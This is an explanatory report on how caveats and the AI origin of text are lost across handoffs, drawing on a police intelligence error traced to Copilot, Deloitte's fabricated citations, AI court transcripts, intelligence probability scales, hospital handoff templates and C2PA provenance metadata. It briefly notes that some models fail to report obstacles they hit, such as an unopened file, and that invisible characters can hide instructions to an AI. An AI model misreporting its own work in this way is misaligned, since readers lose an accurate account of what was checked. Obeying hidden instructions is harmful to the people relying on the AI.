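| "Several" Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

An interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but it did not say which. People clearly made some of the errors without AI. The chief constable later described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption".

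Several people could have caught the invented match. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report did not go through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. The most senior level of the force approved the text. The advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and its members had no obvious reason to look up a football fixture that the police had given them. An officer told the inspectors that the force also used the report for its media messages.

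Information about the AI's role did not reach the chief constable before he gave evidence. On 1 December, he told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not finding out after MPs had asked him about AI in December.

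The text was false and its AI origin was lost. The evidence about the search is confidential, so it is not known whether Copilot's answer also contained a caveat. The interface shows the standard warning that "Copilot may make mistakes", as Briefly's *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake* notes, but the warning appears only at the bottom of the screen, outside the text that someone would copy.

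The force later dropped one hedge between two of its own documents. The October report described 500 to 600 fans as "apparently intentionally targeting Muslim communities". In a letter to the committee on 21 November, the force wrote that the fans had "deliberately targeted Muslim communities". Neither investigation establishes whether an AI system produced the original sentence. Cooke found evidence that fans had targeted individual Muslims but not residential communities, so the original sentence was also inaccurate, although "apparently" had at least marked the claim as uncertain.

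The AI text can't explain the group's decision on the ban, because the invented match first appeared eight days later. The letter of 10 October came before the decision, and Cooke thought its inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended a ban. The force also had real grounds for concern, including high-confidence intelligence about tension in Birmingham. Cooke attributed the one-sided picture of the fans partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. An officer who already expected trouble from these fans would have had little reason to question a search result that matched his expectations.

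In August 2026, the police watchdog IOPC (2026) announced an investigation, still under way, into the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It is alleged, but not established, that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

### An assurance report with invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review a system that enforces the obligations of people on welfare. The department wanted independent assurance that the system worked as intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

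Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that it knew about only some of Deloitte's AI use. After reviewing the business case, it had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and later confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

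The department reviewed the report before release. A second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes an email of 1 July 2025 in which an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were broken footnote links, and three concerned page numbers. Someone had therefore checked the footnotes closely enough to find a stray space in a web address, but that kind of check can't establish whether a book exists or supports the sentence that cites it.

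A welfare academic noticed errors that the review had missed, and a journalist asked the department about them in August. The report cited two books by a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed. It quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs. It also cited an article, under the wrong title, to support a design principle, but according to the journalist's enquiry the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

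Invented references are a particularly harmful kind of falsehood because a reference serves as a source note, and readers take it to mean that the evidence exists and that somebody has read it. Without a note, readers can't tell how good the evidence is, but they aren't misled about it. The official who tested the links might have been more suspicious of a paragraph with no footnotes.

Deloitte's explanation of the errors also left out information. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The employment department disputed this, saying that Deloitte's staff had apologised and spoken of poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed the errors to generative AI. "Poorly transcribed" suggests that a person miscopied a real reference, which a client would fix by correcting the spelling. Knowing about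 the AI would prompt the client to check whether each source existed.

Deloitte sent a revised report on 26 September. According to Fortune (2025), the revised report disclosed the use of an AI system and removed the invented quotations. In its covering letter, Deloitte says the methodology now records the "agreed use" of AI tools in the technical work, which was the use the department had approved. The letter does not mention AI in connection with the citations or the court case. A reader of such a disclosure would learn that AI had helped to analyse code, but might not connect AI with the corrected footnotes.

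Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review was based on code and interviews, but the department worried that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis. The department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte did so. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

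The released documents don't show that Deloitte removed any caveat from an AI draft. As with the police report, the text was false and readers didn't know that AI had produced it. Nobody had written a caveat saying that the citations came from an AI tool and still needed checking.

### Unverified transcripts in court

Courts have dealt with several transcripts that were known from the start to be AI-generated. In *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, a federal court in California had ordered the two sides of a franchise dispute to meet. When the lawyers joined the video call, a transcription service called Otter.ai began recording. By Saunders's account, nobody in the meeting had started it or knew it was running. One side filed the transcript as evidence that the other had admitted breaking an earlier order.

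The judge refused to consider the transcript because, as she wrote in her order of 24 April 2026, "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt* adds that she found both sides generally unfamiliar with how the service worked. Even without the transcript, she concluded that G6 had failed to release $406,958 as ordered.

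The transcript may have been entirely accurate, and the court did not identify any missing caveat in its order. It treated the lack of a check as a reason not to rely on the text. Few managers could reject every unchecked AI summary, and they rarely have an opposing lawyer to point out that a summary hasn't been checked.

In a Michigan case, *U.S. v. Smith*, a caveat about an AI transcript helped the judge catch an error in it. The defence wanted the court to exclude a suspect's statements to the police, and one question was whether he had asked for a lawyer. The government's AI transcript quoted him as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge knew that no court reporter had verified the transcript, so he listened to the recording. The suspect had actually asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

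eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) explains that police must stop questioning a suspect only after a clear request for a lawyer. One wrong word in the AI-generated transcript, "But" in place of "Do", had made a question read much more like a request. The judge rejected the defence's motion based on the recording. To do so, he needed the audio and a reason to spend time on it, as well as a warning on the transcript. An analyst who reads "unverified" on a summary but can't open the recording knows the summary may be wrong but can't check it.

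A Virginia court had started giving parties machine-made transcripts marked as uncertified when a writer who was not involved in a custody case asked for its transcript. The judge found it full of errors and omissions. According to Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*, he refused to release it despite the warning label, partly because such transcripts could mislead readers, "particularly a non-party". People who were at the trial could recognise a mistake, but an outsider would have only the text and a general warning that it might be wrong. The children's interests also weighed heavily in the decision, so other courts might well release a transcript in a less sensitive case.

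The opposite problem arises when a text carries an official's authority. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* describes an Indiana decision from July 2026 in which the judge noticed errors in an official transcript that looked like the work of generative AI. He reminded court reporters that proofreading was their job. The AI's role is inferred from the kind of errors. If he was right, the reporter's name made the transcript look more reliable than the openly unverified one in Michigan, though it may have been checked no more than that one was.

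### Reasons to leave out doubt or the AI's role

The police and Deloitte cases suggest several reasons why people don't pass on doubts about a text or mention that AI produced it, although neither case proves what anyone was thinking. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the use of Copilot in the police case was unauthorised. An employee who has used a forbidden tool can't disclose it without admitting to breaking the rules, so a ban may reduce the use of AI but make the remaining use harder to detect. Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about AI and acknowledged that its staff had not followed it, so permission to disclose is evidently not enough to ensure that people do.

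Money can also discourage people from disclosing that work is unchecked. The department's final payment was for a report that met professional standards, so a consultant who wrote "an AI tool completed these citations and we have not checked them" would have invited the client to ask what it was paying for. Staff at the Norwegian institution may face a milder version of this pressure. Supervisors read the summaries partly to see whether employees are correcting them, so an employee who marks one as unchecked is reporting that she has not done part of her job.

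People also respond to what the next reader asks for. After some of its members challenged the proposal, the advisory group in Birmingham wanted a clearer rationale. The letter and report it then received made stronger and less accurate claims than the first oral briefing. The committee thought the group had given the police a chance to "harden their evidence". A request for "the evidence for and against, and what you haven't been able to confirm" might have produced a different document. A head of purchasing who asks "can you firm this up?" may want the analyst to phone the factory, but the quickest way to comply is to delete "probably".

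Incentives can also favour caution, as in the hospital notes. A doctor who writes "pneumonia" and is wrong may have to defend that word later, while "likely pneumonia" gives her some protection. The police and Deloitte each had something to gain from sounding sure, because the police wanted the advisory group to accept a recommendation and Deloitte was selling assurance. This difference might explain why doctors added hedges to AI drafts while the police wording became more certain, but the texts differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

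People can drop caveats without meaning to conceal anything. Cooke judged that the imbalance in the force's later communications came from carelessness, not deliberate distortion. The people retelling forecasts in Graeber and colleagues' experiment had nothing to hide either. Someone who copies a search result into a briefing may leave out its origin because the template has no place for it.

### Why the published cases are so dramatic

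Before the public can read about an AI error, somebody outside the chain must notice it, and an invented football match or book is much easier to notice than a missing "probably". That person also needs a reason to pursue it, as the academic, the journalist and the opposing lawyers had. Then an institution usually has to force the release of the records. A parliamentary committee and an inspectorate examined the police case, and the Deloitte letters were released under Australia's freedom of information law. A private manufacturer has no comparable duty to publish its purchasing emails.

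The loss of an accurate caveat would fail nearly all these tests. If the supplier delivers by 1 May, nobody will have a reason to reread the board paper, and if it delivers late, the board will probably blame the supplier. Someone would have to find the analyst's original chat and compare it with three later documents to discover that the organization's own staff had dropped a warning. An invented source, by contrast, is wrong whatever happens later, and anyone can show that by checking a library catalogue.

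Published cases are therefore likely to overrepresent pure inventions and underrepresent lost caveats. They also overrepresent public bodies and courts, which leave records that outsiders can obtain. The cases can't show how common either problem is, because they don't include the total amount of AI-generated work. Police and consultants may have used AI in thousands of reports and projects in 2025 without any serious error, or with errors that nobody noticed.

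Successful reviews are even less visible than failed ones. The mistake in the Michigan transcript is known because a judge recorded it in a footnote and a legal blogger wrote about it. If an analyst opens a cited article, finds that it concerns a different supplier and deletes the sentence, the only trace may be a difference between two drafts. University of California Health kept both versions of its notes, so Zhou and colleagues could count ordinary edits in tens of thousands of sections rather than rely on mistakes that became public.

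## Reporting standards and handoff sheets

A template with no place for a caveat makes the caveat easy to leave out. Intelligence agencies and hospitals have instead tried requiring certain caveats, though they did not write these rules for AI drafts. Researchers have mostly tested how well readers understand a caveat, or how much information of any kind gets through, rather than whether a caveat remains after several handoffs.

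### Two scales of likelihood

The mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq was one reason Congress passed a law in 2004 to improve intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, then set common standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires an analyst who states a likelihood to choose from seven levels, each with two approved wordings. British analysts use the similar Probability Yardstick, described in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the British agencies.

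| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
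| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The supplier's 70% chance of delivering on time is "likely" on both scales. But a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds noticeably higher. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A writer who copies the word into another organization's report can therefore change what the caveat means.

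PHIA also warns analysts against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgment without stating it clearly.

### Confidence, sources and dissent

A likelihood doesn't show how good the evidence is, so analysts in both countries separately rate their confidence in the basis for a judgment as high, moderate or low. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that the supplier will probably deliver" may notice only "high confidence" and treat the delivery as nearly certain.

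British analysts base the rating on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the supplier, the way to reduce it would be to read the latest accounts.

A companion US directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires agencies to include sources in every version of a covered report they send out, with a few exceptions. It also strongly encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. If a crisis forces an agency to send a report without sources, it must reissue the report with them within 30 days. Agencies must also keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, usually for at least a year. A similar rule in an office would require the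 analyst to keep the chat that produced the supplier forecast.

However, agencies remove the sourcing from reports they publish, so the directive might not have stopped the 2002 white paper from leaving out the words "Although we have little specific information".

Under the directive, American analysts should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. It does not require them to name the agencies, so "some analysts disagree" might still comply.

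Sir John Scarlett, who had chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee in 2002, told the Iraq Inquiry that the front page of every assessment since the Butler Review had included a box on the intelligence base. The inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* quotes him as saying that the box "spells out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence". In the 2002 assessments, such warnings were in the body of the text, where someone who copied only the key judgments would miss them. PHIA's (2025) common standards for all the assessment bodies ask for a similar description "where appropriate", but not for a front-page box.

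Suppose the purchasing analyst had written a vague sentence about the supplier, and the logistics office thought the delivery would be late. Her sentence would look different under each standard.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague original | "The supplier may well deliver by 1 May, though there are some doubts." |
| US directive | "The supplier is likely to deliver 10,000 units by 1 May, excluding one plant. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on two trade articles and one customer's report, and we could not open the supplier's latest accounts. The logistics office thinks delivery by then is unlikely." |
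| British standards | Box: "Assessment base: two trade articles and one customer's report. We have not seen the supplier's latest accounts." Text: "The supplier is likely to deliver 10,000 units by 1 May, excluding one plant. Analytical confidence: low. Reading the accounts could raise it. The logistics office thinks delivery by then is unlikely." |

Both rewrites are nearly four times as long as the original, which is a drawback on a slide, but most of the extra words explain what the "doubts" are and who has them.

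### Do analysts follow the rules?

ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each of nine standards. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) reports that these grades have risen steadily, but it gives no scores, and the article it cites for the improvement dates from 2011, before the current version of the directive. Some critics it cites dismiss the grading as a way to measure the output of an outdated process. Many critics still accept that the standards are better than what came before.

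Confidence levels have caused more trouble. National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, notes that the 2007 directive did not define them, so agencies applied different criteria. Sentences that gave both a likelihood and a confidence level confused senior readers, which led to the rule against combining them. The disagreements continued after 2015, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. If so, the rating has the same weakness as the supplier forecasts that staff almost always marked "medium".

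The two ratings also overlap. The paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence. This combination makes no sense, because near certainty requires strong evidence. An AI system that fills in two separate fields could easily produce it, so a reviewer should check for it.

An analyst can also follow the scale correctly and still be wrong about the odds. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports tests of about 2,000 national security officials, who shared the overconfidence common among the general public. Training significantly improved their performance and took only two minutes, so an office could train everyone who reviews AI forecasts.

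### Printing the number beside the word

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the American terms as intended. They showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing a term such as "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. Some saw only the words, while others could click a link to the full scale, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

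The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalised people for being precise. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, even though that range is within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that gives such a reader 100%.

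| Format | Average overlap, original measure | Average overlap, revised measure | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets helped much more than the other formats on every measure. Only 47% of the people given a link ever clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences, so for most readers the link was a case of separation. Even with the range in the same sentence, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. The participants were volunteers rather than officials who read such reports for a living, and they only had to interpret the sentences, not pass them on.

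Many analysts resist numbers because a number can look more exact than the evidence allows, and PHIA says it uses words for this reason. The concern is reasonable for the "70%" in the supplier draft, since stated numbers were the worst calibrated measure in Terranova and colleagues' tests of language models. Printing a range beside the word partly addresses this concern. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that tried putting scores out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. According to Barnes, who promoted the practice, the analysts were reluctant at first but got used to it, and the numbers drew more attention to their judgments.

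But a range can be too wide for some decisions. A late delivery would cost the manufacturer €200,000, so if on-time delivery is "likely (55–80%)", the expected loss is between €40,000 and €90,000. The board should buy a backup order that costs €30,000 and refuse one that costs €100,000, but the range doesn't show whether to pay €50,000 for one. A forecast of 70% implies an expected loss of €60,000, so the board should pay. If someone has checked the system's past forecasts and found them well calibrated, the draft should give the single figure. Otherwise the range more fairly describes what is known.

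Writers can also benefit from vague words. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people who had to communicate a numerical estimate used words strategically to persuade their audience. Requiring a numerical range would make it harder for the head of purchasing to present a 55% chance as a confident "likely".

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. This is another reason to print the number, at least in a forecast meant to inform the board rather than steer its decision.

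### The five parts of I-PASS

Hospital rules usually standardise the topics of a handoff but leave the wording to the doctor. In 2011, Amy Starmer and her team developed I-PASS, a sequence for doctors handing patients over to a colleague. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) describes its five parts. The patient in the table is invented.

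| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How ill the patient is and how urgently she needs attention | "Stable, but keep an eye on her" |
| Patient summary | History, treatment so far, current assessment and plan | "Cough and fever for three days. We think it's pneumonia" |
| Action list | Tasks for the next doctor | "Check the blood test at ten" |
| Situation awareness and contingency | What might happen and what to do about it | "If her oxygen drops, scan for a clot" |
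| Synthesis by the receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | "So probably pneumonia, blood test at ten, and a scan if her oxygen drops?" |

The last part is a read-back, in which the recipient repeats the message so that the sender can correct it.

According to Huber and colleagues, a multi-site study estimated that the risk of medical errors fell by 23% and the risk of preventable harm to patients by 30% after hospitals introduced the I-PASS programme. These are large effects for a change in how people talk to one another, but the programme also included training, supervision and changes to how the hospitals worked, so the five headings alone might achieve less. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other improvements during the same period.

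In Huber and colleagues' own simulation, thirty doctors in Geneva took over four patients, answered calls about two more and then handed all six on. Most knew or used no memory aid for handovers, and on average the group passed on only 52% of the information that three senior doctors had agreed was essential. Supervisors did no better than residents, despite averaging 6.5 more years of experience.

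The doctors gave no contingency in 54% of their handoffs. This was not always a mistake, because the senior doctors' list included no contingency for three of the eight possible patients. All participants asked questions when they took over their patients, but only one repeated a handoff back, and only for one patient.

A fixed sequence may not slow busy staff down. Bietke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, tested one called ISOBAR with ambulance crews who brought children to a German hospital. They observed 107 handovers in four phases, two with posters and reminders about the sequence and two without. Between the first and last phases, the average number of key facts passed on rose by 22%, from 6.7 to 8.15, while the average handover time went from 98 seconds to 84, which was not a significant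 difference. Doctors also remembered 16% more of the key information 15 minutes later.

The result is less clear on the trial's main measure, a score for how efficiently the crews conveyed key information. The score rose significantly in the first phase with posters, but in the last phase it was not significantly higher than at the start. Crews followed the sequence in only about half of the guided handovers, and doing so made no significant difference to the results. Perhaps the reminders worked by making people think about what the next person needed to know, in which case a manager would gain little by insisting on every heading.

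### Where a doubtful diagnosis fits

I-PASS has no heading for how sure the doctor is. Illness severity doesn't cover it, because a doctor can be sure or unsure of a diagnosis however serious it is. The doctor can express doubt in the patient summary, as with "We think" in the example. But the summary contained 73% of the information that the Geneva doctors passed on, so a listener could easily miss a short hedge in it.

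The contingency looks like a better place to record doubt. The next doctor learns from "If her oxygen drops, scan for a clot" that the problem may not be pneumonia and what to do about it. Huber and colleagues did not test whether contingencies convey doubt, so this is only an inference from the template's design. The SBAR-DR form is more direct because it has a field for the certainty of the working diagnosis.

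Another trial, Thomas Jefferson University's *Targeted EHR-based Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in the ED*, uses the electronic patient record to prompt doctors about uncertain diagnoses, though it aims to inform patients rather than the next doctor. When an emergency clinician enters an uncertain diagnosis for someone who is going home, the record reminds the clinician to discuss the uncertainty, prints a handout for the patient and links to a checklist for the conversation. The trial has a planned size of 300 participants and was due to complete its main measurements on 31 October 2026. Its registry entry gives no results. The prompt could keep a recorded doubt from being lost when the patient leaves the hospital, but it can't help if the clinician enters a firm diagnosis.

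### A caveat block for AI drafts

An office could borrow from both fields and require a short block of caveats at the top of every AI draft.

| Line | Entry for the supplier forecast |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Likely (55–80%) to deliver by 1 May, excluding one plant |
| Sources | Two trade articles and one customer's report; nobody here has opened the articles |
| Not checked | The supplier's latest accounts |

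This version has no separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. Intelligence agencies have struggled to define such ratings, and the board can learn more from the line on sources.

Anyone who shortens the draft would have to repeat the block, much as US agencies must include sources in every version of a report they send out. The slide and the board paper would then both mention the accounts. The block has about 30 words, so a board member with forty papers would read about 1,200 more words, which takes roughly five minutes. A company could reduce the extra reading by requiring the block only for claims that somebody will act on.

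It is unknown whether people would keep such a block through several handoffs. Results for facts are encouraging. The doctors in Bhabra's study lost almost nothing when they had a printed sheet, and Zeng found that a capable model could copy a complete brief six times with few errors. But neither study tested likelihoods or source notes.

People and models can also fill in the block mechanically, as they can a confidence field. A model that fails to open the accounts might write "none" under "Not checked", since OpenAI's recent models sometimes fail to mention such obstacles. To catch this, somebody would have to compare a sample of blocks with the system's records of which files it opened.

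Editors could also help by labelling each correction with the standard it serves. Bishop describes editors at one US intelligence agency who did this and thought it might make analysts more willing to accept their edits. In an office, a manager who restores a deleted source could label the change "sources", so that the writer learns what to keep next time.

Published rules for AI text already cover part of the block. Federal News Network reports that a US standard issued in December 2024 governs how intelligence agencies cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. According to the commentary site Pangea Research, this was the first version of the standard to set citation requirements for generative AI. A citation can show that an AI system was involved, but it doesn't list the checks that nobody did.

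In Britain, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends that PHIA write guidance on expressing uncertainty in such work. Neither the yardstick guidance nor the common standards that PHIA published in March 2025 mention AI. The intelligence report also found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched findings when non-AI sources supported them. The line on sources should therefore show which evidence a person has seen. Rules that require all three lines are hard to find, so a company that wants them will probably have to write its own.

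Read-back is easier to introduce. Before the head of purchasing shows his slide, he could send the analyst one line: "I'm telling the board that delivery is on track for 1 May." She would probably reply that on-time delivery is only likely, and that nobody has seen the accounts. Without that exchange, she may assume he understood her email. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which doctors failed to convey the most important point about a patient in 60% of cases, although they were convinced the listener had understood it.

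However, a read-back only compares a text with the version just before it. If the finance office asks the head of purchasing to confirm "The supplier will deliver by 1 May", he may well say yes, because the sentence matches his slide. For an expensive decision, the finance office should check its wording with the analyst, or against the original draft if the office can still find it.

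## Provenance metadata and whether it survives copying

The finance office in the supplier example can check its wording against the original AI draft only if it knows that the draft exists. The office could learn this from provenance metadata, a machine-readable record of where content came from and how it was edited. A simple example is the date and camera model stored in a digital photo. The record can be in the file itself or in a database that the file links to. Developers have mostly built such records for images and video. They are harder to maintain for text because people seldom pass on a whole text unchanged.

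### Describing where a text came from

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out PROV, a general model for describing the history of a document or almost anything else, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a standard. The documentation of prov, a software library for working with the model, explains its three basic elements. An entity is a thing with "some fixed aspects", such as a file. An activity happens over time and involves entities, as when someone edits a document. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or a program.

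The "fixed aspects" matter for documents. If the analyst changes one word of the draft, the changed draft counts as a new entity derived from the old one, so both versions have a place in the record. For the supplier example, the full history would look like this:

| Entity | Activity | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Generating text | AI system, at the analyst's request | Two trade articles, one customer's report |
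| Email | Shortening | Purchasing analyst | Draft |
| Slide | Summarising | Head of purchasing | Email, price quotation |
| Board paper | Rewording | Finance office | Slide |

With this, the finance office could trace the board paper back to the draft in three steps. It could also see that an AI system made the forecast, which was not clear from the analyst's "I think".

But the table would look the same if every caveat had reached the board. "Derived from" is true of both a faithful copy and a misleading summary, so somebody would still have to compare the new version with the draft. Somebody also has to write each row, because PROV only provides a way to describe history. If the head of purchasing types his slide and records nothing, the trail from the board paper ends at the slide.

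### How C2PA ties a record to a file

Anyone who can edit a PROV record can falsify it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, developed a standard that makes such changes detectable. The C2PA specification describes how to store information about a file so that others can verify it, using digital signatures that reveal tampering. For an AI draft, it would work roughly as follows:

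1. The AI program writes assertions, which are short statements about the file, such as that an AI model generated it and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma.
3. It lists the assertions and the hash in one record and signs that record with a private key that only the signer holds.
4. It puts the assertions, the record and the signature together in a package called a manifest, and stores the manifest in the file.

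The recipient's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If the analyst has changed "about 70%" to "about 90%", the new hash won't match the signed one. Correcting a spelling mistake would also cause a mismatch, so the recipient can tell that something changed but not whether the change matters. An editing program that supports the standard avoids the mismatch by adding a new manifest that refers to the old one.

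The standard covers PDFs and common office formats as well as images and video. Those files can therefore hold a manifest, but the program on the analyst's computer may not write one or keep it.

### Hiding a record in plain text

An office document can store hidden data, but plain text, which people paste into chat messages and web forms, consists only of characters. C2PA's implementation guidance gives text as an example of a format that can't hold a manifest and suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository. The recipient then needs access to the repository and a way to find the manifest that belongs to the text.

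More recent versions of the standard do put manifests in text. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods. On a web page, the manifest goes in the page's code or behind a link. In structured text, such as a program or a Markdown file, it goes in a comment or in the settings block at the top. Docs.rs' *c2pa-structured-text* shows it between two marker lines visible in the raw file.

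The third method stores the manifest in plain text as invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which normally follow a visible character and select one of its forms. A byte has 256 possible values, so a program can turn each byte of the manifest into one selector. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to the supplier draft, which has about 210 visible ones. A web form with a limit of 1,000 characters would reject the text or cut it off, and the person filling in the form would not see why.

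Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, told Unicode's technical committee that C2PA's method of embedding metadata breaks the Unicode rules on what variation selectors may be used for. They acknowledge that C2PA's choice of characters is good in one respect, because they are unlikely to disrupt searching or text display. Other proposals for invisible markers have had that problem, and Unicode has abandoned several of them. But a program that removes characters with no valid function would have good reason to remove these selectors. Security software has another reason, because attackers can use invisible characters to hide instructions to an AI system from human readers.

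The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content exempts free-form text from signed metadata because such text can't carry it, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final version. That reasoning appears to conflict with C2PA's third method, but it probably describes most chat windows better. An analyst who copies a paragraph from a chatbot should therefore assume that she has copied only the words.

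### Attaching a caveat to a claim

A signed manifest can show that a particular AI system generated the draft on 14 April and that nobody has changed it since. But the board can't learn from it that the forecast is only 70% likely to come true, or that nobody has read the accounts. To carry a caveat, the manifest needs a field that contains the caveat and identifies the claim it limits. Otherwise, a reader who finds "about 70%" in the metadata of a ten-page report can't tell which prediction it applies to.

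Researchers, mainly in the life sciences, have developed a format that works at this level, called a nanopublication. It contains a single machine-readable claim, the claim's sources, and who published it and when. In the supplier example, the claim would be the delivery of 10,000 units by 1 May, and its sources would include the two articles and the customer's report. Anyone who reuses the claim can cite the nanopublication's identifier, which leads back to the evidence.

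The drawback is that somebody has to turn prose into separate formal statements. That is worthwhile for a database of thousands of findings about genes, which researchers will search for years, but much less so for an email that the head of purchasing will read once. A language model could do the conversion, but it could drop a condition, as the weak model in Zeng's experiment lost facts when it first converted briefs into JSON.

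Sentence-level citations are a lighter version of the same idea. Many AI search tools put a link after each sentence or group of sentences, which ties claims to sources without any formal language. But a citation can only point to something the system found, so the most useful caveat in the draft, "I could not open the supplier's latest accounts", would have no citation. A link also doesn't show how strongly the source supports the sentence.

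C2PA allows organizations to define their own assertions, so the manufacturer could combine these approaches in one record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier will deliver 10,000 units by 1 May, excluding one plant |
| Likelihood | About 70% |
| Sources | Two trade articles, one customer's report |
| Not checked | Supplier's latest accounts (file would not open) |
| Written by | AI system, at the purchasing analyst's request |
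| Reviewed by | Nobody yet |
| Original | Draft 214, in the purchasing archive |
| Signature | Covers the draft and every field above |

A company might require the likelihood, the sources and the missing check at the top of every draft. Recording these caveats as metadata makes them searchable, so the finance office could find every forecast in next month's board papers that relies on unread accounts. But other firms' software would have no reason to display fields that one manufacturer invented.

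### From the draft to the board paper

What happens to this record depends on how each person passes on the draft. The outcomes below follow mostly from how the formats work, and a particular product may preserve more or less of the record.

If the analyst sends the file itself, the record embedded in it goes too. C2PA works best in this case. The head of purchasing still has to open the file in a program that displays the record, because an email preview may show him only the text.

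If she copies a paragraph into an email, she leaves behind anything stored elsewhere in the file, such as in a comment block or the code of a web page. Invisible characters are designed for this situation, and they persist through copying and pasting, according to the PyPI library's developer. But if they are all at the end of the draft, she copies them only if she selects the end. If she copies the whole draft and then shortens it, the invisible characters may survive, but the hash will no longer match the words. The recipient's software would then report a broken record, which looks more suspicious than having none.

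Exporting a document to PDF creates a new file with different bytes, so the old hash can't match it. An export program that supports C2PA can include the old manifest in the new file's history and sign the result. A program without C2PA support will produce a normal-looking PDF with no provenance record. The visible text, including any caveats, stays the same in both cases.

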